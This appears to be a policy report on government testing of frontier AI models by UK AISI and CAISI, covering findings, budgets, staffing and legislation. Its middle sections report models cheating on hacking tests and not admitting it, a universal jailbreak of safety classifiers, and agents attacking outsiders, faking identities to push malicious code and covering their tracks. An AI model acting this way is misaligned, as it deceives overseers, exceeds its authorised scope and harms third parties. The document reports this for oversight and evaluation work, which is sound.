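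The wider network of national institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also concentrates on methods. According to NIST, it has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work. In a joint exercise the year before, institutes from several countries tried ways of testing agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. Shared methods, such as a common token budget, make it easier for one government to judge another's results.

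UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and many of the tests that go with it. With Inspect, a few engineers and a powerful enough computer, a new government institute that no developer has ever briefed can start testing the latest open-weight model the day its weights are released. UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests that such a model would have roughly the hacking ability that the best closed models had four to seven months earlier.

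## What have government tests found, and what did they change?

Most of what the public knows about government tests of American models comes from UK AISI. In 2026, its testers found that new models had improved at hacking faster than its own trend predicted, and that some of them attacked people and organisations outside the test. The effects of these government tests are harder to trace. Public sources give evidence of about eight. Most are repairs to safeguards or warnings to outsiders, and only one is a delayed release.

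### The joint tests of 2024 and the repairs of 2025

AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, 2024, and of OpenAI's o1 on December 18, when both models were already on sale. The tests showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model together, but neither evaluation led to a publicly known change in the model tested. Models at the time also gave less cause for concern. AISI said in 2026 that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

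The work in 2025 had more visible effects. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched that July, could operate a computer and use websites where its user had logged in. In September, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in it. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. CAISI had early access to the product but red-teamed the released version, so it found the flaws after launch.

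UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI said it changed its software or retrained its classifiers in response to some of them.

Anthropic let both agencies attack early versions of the classifiers it was developing for models such as Claude Opus 4. The testers found misleading wording that got requests past the classifiers, and Anthropic patched the weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack because it decided that blocking this one jailbreak would not be enough. In its account of the work, also from September 2025, Anthropic doesn't say how long either repair took.

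Later safeguards were harder to break. According to the UK government, the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations. If the first search took ten minutes, the second would take nearly seven hours, which is enough to deter a casual user but less than a day's work for an expert. In February 2026, AISI also introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may soon be a poor measure of a safeguard's strength.

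### Measuring hacking ability by the length of a task

UK AISI tracks progress over several years using the time horizon, the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of self-contained tasks, and compares those times with the model's success rates.

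Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, measured by how long the work takes an expert. The model itself may have taken much more or less time.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A length of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the older rate and about 94 minutes at the newer one.

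The February figure probably understates the current pace. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which the institute reported on later that spring, did much better than either trend predicted. The institute could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 if any one model is left out. METR's results for software engineering, a broader skill, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

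The human times are less reliable, because UK AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If every estimate were twice the true time, each model's score would be too high, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the estimates were off by a different factor for long tasks than for short ones. This is possible, because the institute has only a few actual timings for its longest tasks.

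A more urgent problem is that the tasks have become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. The next model could be far better than either and get nearly the same score.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

UK AISI also used harder tests. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

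The newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The older version had got stuck in that simulation's ordinary computer network, so its failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones", chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 about 37% of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

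Both simulations are easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it was inside. It advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access and keep thorough logs. Anthropic had kept the model from general release, so this advice came out before most attackers could use the model.

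Some sceptics thought the alarm was exaggerated. One of their arguments, relayed in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks but its launch caused no catastrophe. UK AISI's results support the claim that the models performed similarly. But the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that they were harmless, because the public got GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, while UK AISI normally switches off the cyber classifiers for its hacking tests. Some organisations may also have improved their defences after the warnings about Mythos Preview.

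### Cheating in the tests

A high score is useful only if the model got it by doing the task. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked tried to cheat on some of the institute's hacking tasks. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which suggests that cheating depends more on how a developer trains a model than on the model's ability.

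The testers could not rely on the models to admit cheating. When asked about their conduct, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often tried to cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The institute used another language model to search the records for cheating, and acknowledged that this model may have missed some cases.

UK AISI's staff read the test transcripts before publishing a capability result, and to their knowledge no published score includes successful cheating by a model. This takes time, which is a problem when testers have only a week or two. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

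In one case, UK AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute published an account of the incident on July 21, 2026. Four days later, agents in another of its tests began attacking outsiders.

### The 122 runs

In the July test, UK AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models. It had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. The published totals give this breakdown:

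| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code.

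The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier.

Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so again. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts, so the runs influenced one another. The five other models took no such actions, but that isn't very reassuring because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that took such actions in one run in five would still have a 13% chance of taking none in nine runs.

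The institute's own choices contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The institute also had not forbidden the agents to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

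The unsanctioned activity started on July 25, but nobody was watching the agents in real time. UK AISI's security team noticed it on July 28, when data left a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

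It has since promised to justify internet access case by case, monitor tests as they run, and check that each task has a legitimate solution. It also worked with GitHub, where the agent had posted its code, to remove what the agents had left behind. Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts as well.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second organisation disclosed cases similar to UK AISI's on the same day, August 4, and that some of the attempts had succeeded.

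### GPT-6 Astra

After the incident, UK AISI built a test for this kind of behaviour and ran it on OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, before launch. OpenAI published the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it released the model.

In the simulation, the model faces a difficult hacking task, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models write the replies to its commands, so it can't reach a real network. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the testers ruled out internet use more explicitly in the instructions, it did so in 2 of 500.

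A clearer instruction is therefore an easy and effective precaution, at least for this model, but it isn't sufficient by itself. At a rate of 2 in 500, an agency that ran such a test 122 times would still have about a 39% chance of at least one attack. Ordinary tests should be safer, because UK AISI designed the simulation to tempt the model.

Astra often requested permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws that showed it was. UK AISI could not yet say how much this influenced the attacks. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation.

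Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests. In one, the company planted a second flag in the software surrounding some very hard hacking tasks, where the model was not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to steal it in 55.4% of runs, but Astra never tried. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. UK AISI, by contrast, found that Astra attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors did. Both results can be correct, because a model may leave one kind of forbidden target alone and attack another. Together they are the clearest public example of a government test finding something the developer's tests had missed.

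UK AISI also studied whether people could still follow Astra's reasoning. A monitor has less to read when a model can do more without writing out its steps, so UK AISI tested how well models solved mathematics problems that way. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

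UK AISI had planned to monitor its hacking tests using the summaries of Astra's reasoning that OpenAI gives users, but up to 80% of these were missing in long simulated hacking runs. It also ran out of time to check whether Astra could evade a monitor while working as an agent.

### Counting the consequences

The table includes a consequence only if a public source links it to a government test of an American developer's model or safeguards. It lists results under "a government warned" only if UK AISI published them with advice for others, because any state agency's results inform its own government.

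| Consequence | Public examples | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw fixed | The flaws in ChatGPT Agent; the wording that got past Anthropic's classifiers | 2 |
| A safeguard strengthened | Anthropic's redesigned safeguards; OpenAI's changes after the reports on biological misuse | 2 |
| A release delayed | GPT-5.6 | 1, doubtful |
| A government warned | Mythos Preview; the faster trend in hacking ability; the July incident | 3 |

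GPT-5.6 is a doubtful case because no public source shows that a test result led officials to ask for a limited launch. Claude Fable 5 doesn't count, since the government acted after a report from Amazon. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested that model a few days before the shutdown, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The unnamed models that the administration reportedly rejected might belong in the table, but nobody has said what tests they failed. The warning about encryption came from the developers.

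The warnings are the hardest to trace to government tests. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which has published its own advice on frontier AI, but other evidence may have led to the same advice. A repair is easier to confirm, because the developer can repeat the attack and see whether it still works.

Tests can also help a model reach the market. If CAISI's results on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reassured officials, testing shortened the restrictions on both models. The four categories in the table don't include this effect.

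### What the public record leaves out

The eight examples can't be used to calculate a success rate. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research into more than 30 systems. That research overlaps by an unknown amount with CAISI's 40-plus evaluations, which also include Chinese models. Most of CAISI's results are unpublished.

UK AISI and CAISI are hard to compare by their published findings. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer weaknesses, but it may also have found just as many in classified tests, or reported them privately to developers that chose not to publish them.

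Developers have reasons not to publish everything testers find. Disclosing a flaw they haven't fixed would help attackers, and disclosing a warning they ignored would embarrass them. They have more reason to publicize a flaw they fixed in a day, which makes both the company and the testers look good. The public examples therefore probably make testing look more effective than it is, though the Astra card shows that a developer will sometimes publish an unflattering result. NIST writes that CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a company can also decline to make a change without the public hearing of it.

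Even a complete record would not show what would have happened without the tests. OpenAI's staff might have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent a week later, or a criminal might have found them first. It is also unclear how much the government tests contributed to the 40-fold rise in the time needed for a jailbreak, because developers' own red teams and other outside testers were also working on the same safeguards.

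Agencies and developers could find out with little effort which test findings were new to the developer. Before an agency delivers its report, the developer could give it a sealed list of the weaknesses its staff already know about, to be compared with the report. The comparison would not show how soon someone else would have made the new findings.

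## What keeps agencies from building the capacity to test?

UK AISI has a much longer public record of findings than CAISI, and several times the money and staff. CAISI also lost two directors in 2026, no statute establishes it, and offices closer to the president work on the same subject. A bigger budget would solve some of these problems but barely affect others.

### How little money CAISI has

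Transformer put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

For fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, Congress set a minimum for NIST's spending on AI research and measurement but a maximum for CAISI, the part of NIST that tests frontier models. NIST had to spend "no less than" $55 million, of which "up to" $10 million could go through CAISI, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives CAISI's existing budget as $11 million.

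The loan is harder to trace. It came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which GSA runs to pay for better computer systems across the federal government. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) confirms that the fund awarded $10 million to CAISI's predecessor in July 2024. NIST's accounts show a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in 2025 and none in 2026. They don't mention CAISI, though the amount would fit a first instalment. The official figures therefore establish $10 million or $11 million for 2026, and the source for the other $5 million is Transformer's reporting.

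Transformer puts CAISI's funding at $15 million and UK AISI's at just under $90 million, almost six times as much. The Associated Press story carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts them at $10 million and about $80 million, a ratio of about eight. The ratios differ because the two outlets give different figures for CAISI, while their figures for the British budget are fairly close.

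The tokens for one expensive evaluation would cost about $178,000, or 1.2% of CAISI's $15 million budget. This estimate assumes that each of the 71 hacking challenges in McFadyen and colleagues' study is run five times with 50 million tokens per run, for a total of 17.75 billion tokens at $10 per million. The true cost would be lower, because some runs finish early and developers may not charge the government. Ten specialists working on the results for six weeks would add about $166,000 in salaries, at the lower of NIST's two specialist rates.

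CAISI can afford to run these tests once, but running them on 20 model versions in a year would take nearly a quarter of its budget for tokens alone. A human uplift study costs more than testing one model version. With 150 volunteers and an assumed $8,000 each for pay, laboratory time and supervision, it would cost $1.2 million, or 8% of the budget, and would cover one kind of misuse with one generation of models.

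### The request for more

The Trump administration has asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget, to $27 million in fiscal 2027. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million, apparently because it counts an inflation adjustment across NIST's AI work as part of CAISI's increase.

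Under the budget document's targets, CAISI would publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029 if it receives the increase. Without the increase, it would publish four, rising to five. The price of an evaluation can't be found by dividing $11 million by four, which gives $2.75 million per report, because the same budget covers confidential tests and work on standards.

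Members of Congress began asking in August about the halt to CAISI's publications, according to ABC News. If the halt continues, CAISI will miss the target that is supposed to justify its larger budget, no matter how many models it tests in private.

Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the current stopgap law expires on December 11. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to roughly the previous year's spending, so CAISI can't plan on the increase. A House draft would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, with no separate figure for CAISI.

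The same Senate summary lists $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office that handled the restrictions on Fable 5. That is about 15 times what the administration wants for CAISI. The bureau has far more to do than CAISI, including enforcing controls on many other products, but its head told Congress that it relies on CAISI to assess models.

CAISI's increase would also come at the expense of other NIST programmes. The administration wants to cut NIST's biotechnology programme by 35% and its cybersecurity programme by 5%. CAISI tests models in both fields, so it might gain evaluators while NIST loses money for related research.

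### Hiring people who could work at a lab

The 2027 request would add 34 posts, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. NIST's entire AI programme had 93 posts in 2026, and CAISI's staff are only part of that. According to Transformer's count, UK AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI.

Of the new posts, 21 would pay $143,913 a year and ten would pay $169,279. The other three are support jobs. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised research jobs at $300,000 or more, before any shares. A senior tester at CAISI would therefore earn a little over half the salary a lab might offer.

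Doubling all 34 salaries to close that gap would add $4.9 million a year before benefits, less than a third of the increase the administration has already requested. The limits on federal pay are a harder problem. Congress can make exceptions for people it calls "critical technical experts", and several bills would do so. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay them above the usual limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In the Senate, the text of S. 3952 published by the US Congress includes a section on expanding the authority to hire them.

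Hiring also takes time. NIST has budgeted for the new posts to be vacant for an average of a quarter of their first year. Anyone who tests models with classified questions also needs a security clearance, and the background check for top-secret work can take many months. The government normally gives clearances only to US citizens, and many of the best AI researchers in the country are foreign citizens. CAISI can hire people who already have clearances more quickly from the NSA or the national laboratories, but those employers need them too.

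People who know frontier models well have often worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. That experience helps a tester notice when a company's explanation doesn't make sense, but it can also create a conflict of interest.

Federal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. A researcher who arrives with Anthropic shares can't simply join a test of Anthropic's next model. They might also have to stay out of tests of OpenAI's models, since bad news for OpenAI could make Anthropic's shares more valuable. Selling the shares solves most of this, but the researcher gives up any later gains and may struggle to find a buyer while the company is private. Friendships with former colleagues, or the hope of returning to a lab, are harder for an ethics office to handle. A very strict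 rule on conflicts of interest would leave CAISI with few people who have trained a frontier model.

### How Britain recruited

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister, so researchers could expect somebody powerful to read their findings. The taskforce also hired well-known people early, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, which gave other researchers colleagues they wanted to work with.

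In its 2025 job advertisements, the institute also supplemented ordinary civil service salaries with a technical allowance. For the most senior technical posts, this brought total pay to about £145,000, more than twice the basic salary. Labs could still offer far more, but the allowance made the job affordable for someone who wanted to do it for other reasons.

Those other reasons probably matter a lot. A researcher at the institute can work on unreleased models from several competing companies, which nobody at one of those companies can do. The institute also has links to the centre of government. Transformer reports that Leung, now the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became interim director in September 2025.

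CAISI could copy the pay allowance if Congress let it, and it already offers similar access to models. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. The agency can evidently recruit good people in small numbers, but it has had more trouble offering them a stable place to work.

### Three leaders in one year

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

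The Commerce Department gave a milder account to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. It thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, Burns was still in the process of joining when the department picked someone else. The two accounts differ partly on when a new official's job begins. Neither suggests that Burns, who had very little time at CAISI, did anything wrong there.

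The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after about three months. Since then the head of NIST, an agency with the equivalent of about 2,500 full-time staff, has also served as CAISI's acting director.

The evaluators know their work, so a testing centre can run for a while without a permanent director. But someone has to negotiate with developers, defend the budget and tell a cabinet secretary when a test result doesn't support what the secretary wants to do. An acting director with another large job has less time for this.

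Burns's removal may also discourage other researchers at the labs, particularly at Anthropic, from taking government jobs. Someone who gives up a well-paid job, and perhaps sells shares, takes a large risk if they can lose the new post within a week. Higher pay would make up for only part of that risk.

### Reporting to the White House

The three senior CAISI officials whom the administration plans to move to the White House would then report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

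Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, later told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Critics told the news agency that the administration could politicise decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons and might soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

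Britain's experience gives some support to the second view, since UK AISI has benefited from its links to the prime minister. But if an arrangement is informal and nobody has written down who may see, change or withhold a finding, an evaluator who gets an unwelcome result can't point to a rule that protects it. No public evidence shows that the White House has altered a CAISI result, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had, because CAISI isn't publishing.

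### A centre without a statute

Lutnick formed CAISI by taking over and renaming a Biden-era body, though Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as an entity he created within the Commerce Department. The article is right that CAISI rests on the secretary's authority, so a secretary can rename it, change its duties or move its staff without asking Congress. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

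This matters more because many other offices want a say. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the contest as it stood in June, shortly after the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Lutnick was discussing access to advanced models at the G7 summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been Amazon's point of contact when the company raised its concerns, although the Treasury doesn't oversee AI testing. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had helped reopen talks with Anthropic. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing the work of David Sacks, who favours a lighter approach. Fall, who then led CAISI, was holding technical meetings in Washington.

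Cairncross was also holding technical meetings. Axios' sources said he thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. The NSA also has a claim, because the June executive order lets its director set the cyber threshold.

This kind of rivalry takes up a small centre's time. The same few experts may have to brief several offices and answer their questions, sometimes during a test. It also lets a company take its complaint to whichever office is friendliest. Developers can't be sure that an understanding with CAISI will bind anyone else. Meanwhile, the White House was also losing technical staff. Sriram Krishnan, another of the administration's main AI advisers, and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, were both planning to leave.

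### What two bills would change

Two proposals from 2026 would give CAISI a basis in law. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* in Congress on June 18. Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan also released the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft, two days after the June executive order.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
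| Money it would authorise | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 |
| Legal status | Writes the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation | Writes the centre into law and moves it out of NIST, within the Commerce Department |
| New powers | None over developers; orders a study of whether it needs more | Licensing the outside auditors that large developers must hire |
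| Hiring | A capped number of critical technical experts | Critical technical experts paid above the usual limits |
| Progress | Approved in committee in June; not law | Never introduced as a whole |

The figures in the first row are easy to misread because an authorisation from Congress only permits spending up to a certain amount, and a separate appropriation provides the money. If the first bill passed and Congress then appropriated $10 million, CAISI would have $10 million.

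The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill requires the federal AI security centre to be established within 60 days of enactment (House Science Committee, 2026). Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Another amendment, also withdrawn, would have removed the cap on the number of technical experts. Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the centre would need. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but didn't want to endanger the bill.

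Transformer gives a more technical reason for the lower figure, a procedural rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. That ceiling was $20 million, so the members who know CAISI's work best could not raise its budget by themselves, even though they agreed it should be higher.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million, CAISI could do "something similar to what they're really doing but maybe a little bit better". The bill's main benefit would be stability, because a future secretary couldn't close the centre with a memo, and a researcher thinking of joining could expect it to exist in three years. The bill wouldn't prevent another abrupt change of director.

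It would also order a study of which department should house the centre. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety testing. The Energy Department has secure facilities and supercomputers, and the Defense Department knows more about military uses. But a move would interrupt the centre's work and might put off companies that are comfortable with NIST. An agency with its own military or intelligence uses for the models would also have a different conflict of interest.

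The Great American AI Act would do more to change CAISI's position. The Act's $100 million a year for the centre is a little more than either estimate of UK AISI's budget. The centre would also license auditors, and large developers would need a licensed auditor, which would make the centre something close to a regulator. Developers wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice, but they would have to report hazards the auditor found, and could face civil penalties of $1 million per violation. Some of the extra money would have to pay for this new work rather than for testing models.

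The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, which Transformer judged had all but ended its chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass it in pieces. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* identifies the FRONTIER Act as the piece on audits and transparency reports. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, has its own section on CAISI. Several bills now contain some version of the same idea, and all of them will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes them first.

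### Computers and secure places to test

CAISI doesn't need much computing power of its own to test a closed model, because the model usually stays on the developer's servers. It can need much more for the largest open-weight models, which may require at least one server with eight advanced chips for each copy, and testers want many copies running at once. NIST's request includes $1.8 million for equipment, which would buy four such servers if each costs $400,000.

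CAISI could rent computing power instead. The request includes several million dollars for outside services and research contracts but gives no figure for computing. Anthropic has promised computing power to help the government test its models. This saves public money, but a centre that depends on such help can run only as many tests as the company is willing to support.

Classified testing needs special rooms and networks that security officials have approved. The developer must either connect its model to an approved network or hand over a copy, which puts its most valuable property on someone else's machines. Ordinary work is also slower, because engineers who need new software must wait for someone to check it and bring it in. CAISI can borrow facilities from the agencies in its TRAINS taskforce, but must work around their schedules.

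Unclassified tests need protection too, as UK AISI learned in July when agents in its simulated network attacked real people. A safer set-up would keep local copies of the tools agents need, imitate the websites they might visit, and alert a person when something unexpected happens. Engineers have to build this and keep it up to date. Better funding doesn't guarantee that they will, since nobody was watching UK AISI's agents in real time even though it had far more money than CAISI.

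Congress has shown some interest in shared facilities. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) includes a programme to help create AI testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out systems. NIST has also announced a "sequestered" testbed for researchers, run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. In a sequestered test, the questions stay with the tester, so developers can't train their models on them. NIST's testbed appears to be the project that *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. It should help with ordinary measurements, but agencies would still need a secure place to run a hacking agent.

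### Tests that wear out

UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, hacking tests quickly become too easy. If the hardest task in a set is four times as long as the longest one today's best model can complete, models will be able to complete it after two doublings, or a little over nine months.

At that rate, the models' time horizon would double 5.1 times in two years, growing about 34-fold. The strongest models had a time horizon of about 14 hours with the institute's largest token budget, so a test meant to last two years would need tasks that take a human expert about 480 hours, or 12 working weeks.

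Experts then have to do each task to find out how long it takes. At CAISI's higher specialist salary, 12 weeks of one expert's time costs about $39,000. A set of 20 tasks with three experts on each would cost about $2.3 million, or 16% of CAISI's budget, before anyone had tested a model. If progress has sped up, as the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest it may have, the tasks would become too easy for new models sooner.

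An agency can save money by using experts' estimates instead of timed attempts, as UK AISI did for most of its tasks. It can also share tests with other agencies, though wider sharing makes a leak more likely. It is cheaper to give models real software and see what flaws they find, because such a test has no fixed top score. But someone must check every reported flaw, and people who can do that are among the hardest to hire.

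### Which problems money could solve

From the easiest to solve with money to the hardest, the obstacles rank roughly like this:

| Obstacle | What more money would do |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Solve most of it within months |
| Worn-out tests | Pay for new ones, as long as the money continues every year |
| Too few staff | Help a lot, though recruitment would take a year or more |
| Secure rooms and test environments | Pay for them, but not speed up security approval much |
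| Pay, clearances and conflicts of interest | Help little unless Congress or the agencies change the rules |
| Unstable leadership and political pressure | Almost nothing |
| Lack of legal authority | Nothing |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. An agency with enough secure facilities might rank staffing first, and one that can already pay well might rank clearances higher.

UK AISI has found many weaknesses without any legal power over developers, so more money would probably help CAISI find more even if Congress changed nothing else. The money would do much less to get other officials to use the results. Fall had reportedly been briefed on what Fable 5 could do, but people in other offices decided to restrict it.

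## Who should do the testing, and who should see the results?

With more money, CAISI could run more tests, but the government would still have to decide whether CAISI should be the main tester and who should read its findings. Both questions became urgent in June 2026, when the White House gave the NSA a leading part in testing and officials told CAISI to stop publishing. Some people want a civilian science body to test models and publish its work, while others trust intelligence agencies to do the testing in secret. Other proposals would bring in independent assessors, or have Congress require models to pass tests before release. Congress could combine these ideas, since a law can name any of these bodies as the tester.

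### A civilian body that publishes

On June 30, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials in support of CAISI (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA, and asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible".

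A civilian body like CAISI may not know enough to judge the worst dangers. How much a new hacking skill matters depends partly on what foreign intelligence services can already do, which CAISI can't learn from published research. Publishing test results to warn hospitals would also inform criminals.

CAISI's supporters can answer that it already borrows classified expertise through the TRAINS taskforce, and that it could keep some findings secret and publish others. UK AISI works this way, and its publications have not obviously deterred developers, since OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra only weeks after UK AISI had reported misconduct by GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI can less credibly promise candour because, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials have been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

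### Intelligence agencies that work in secret

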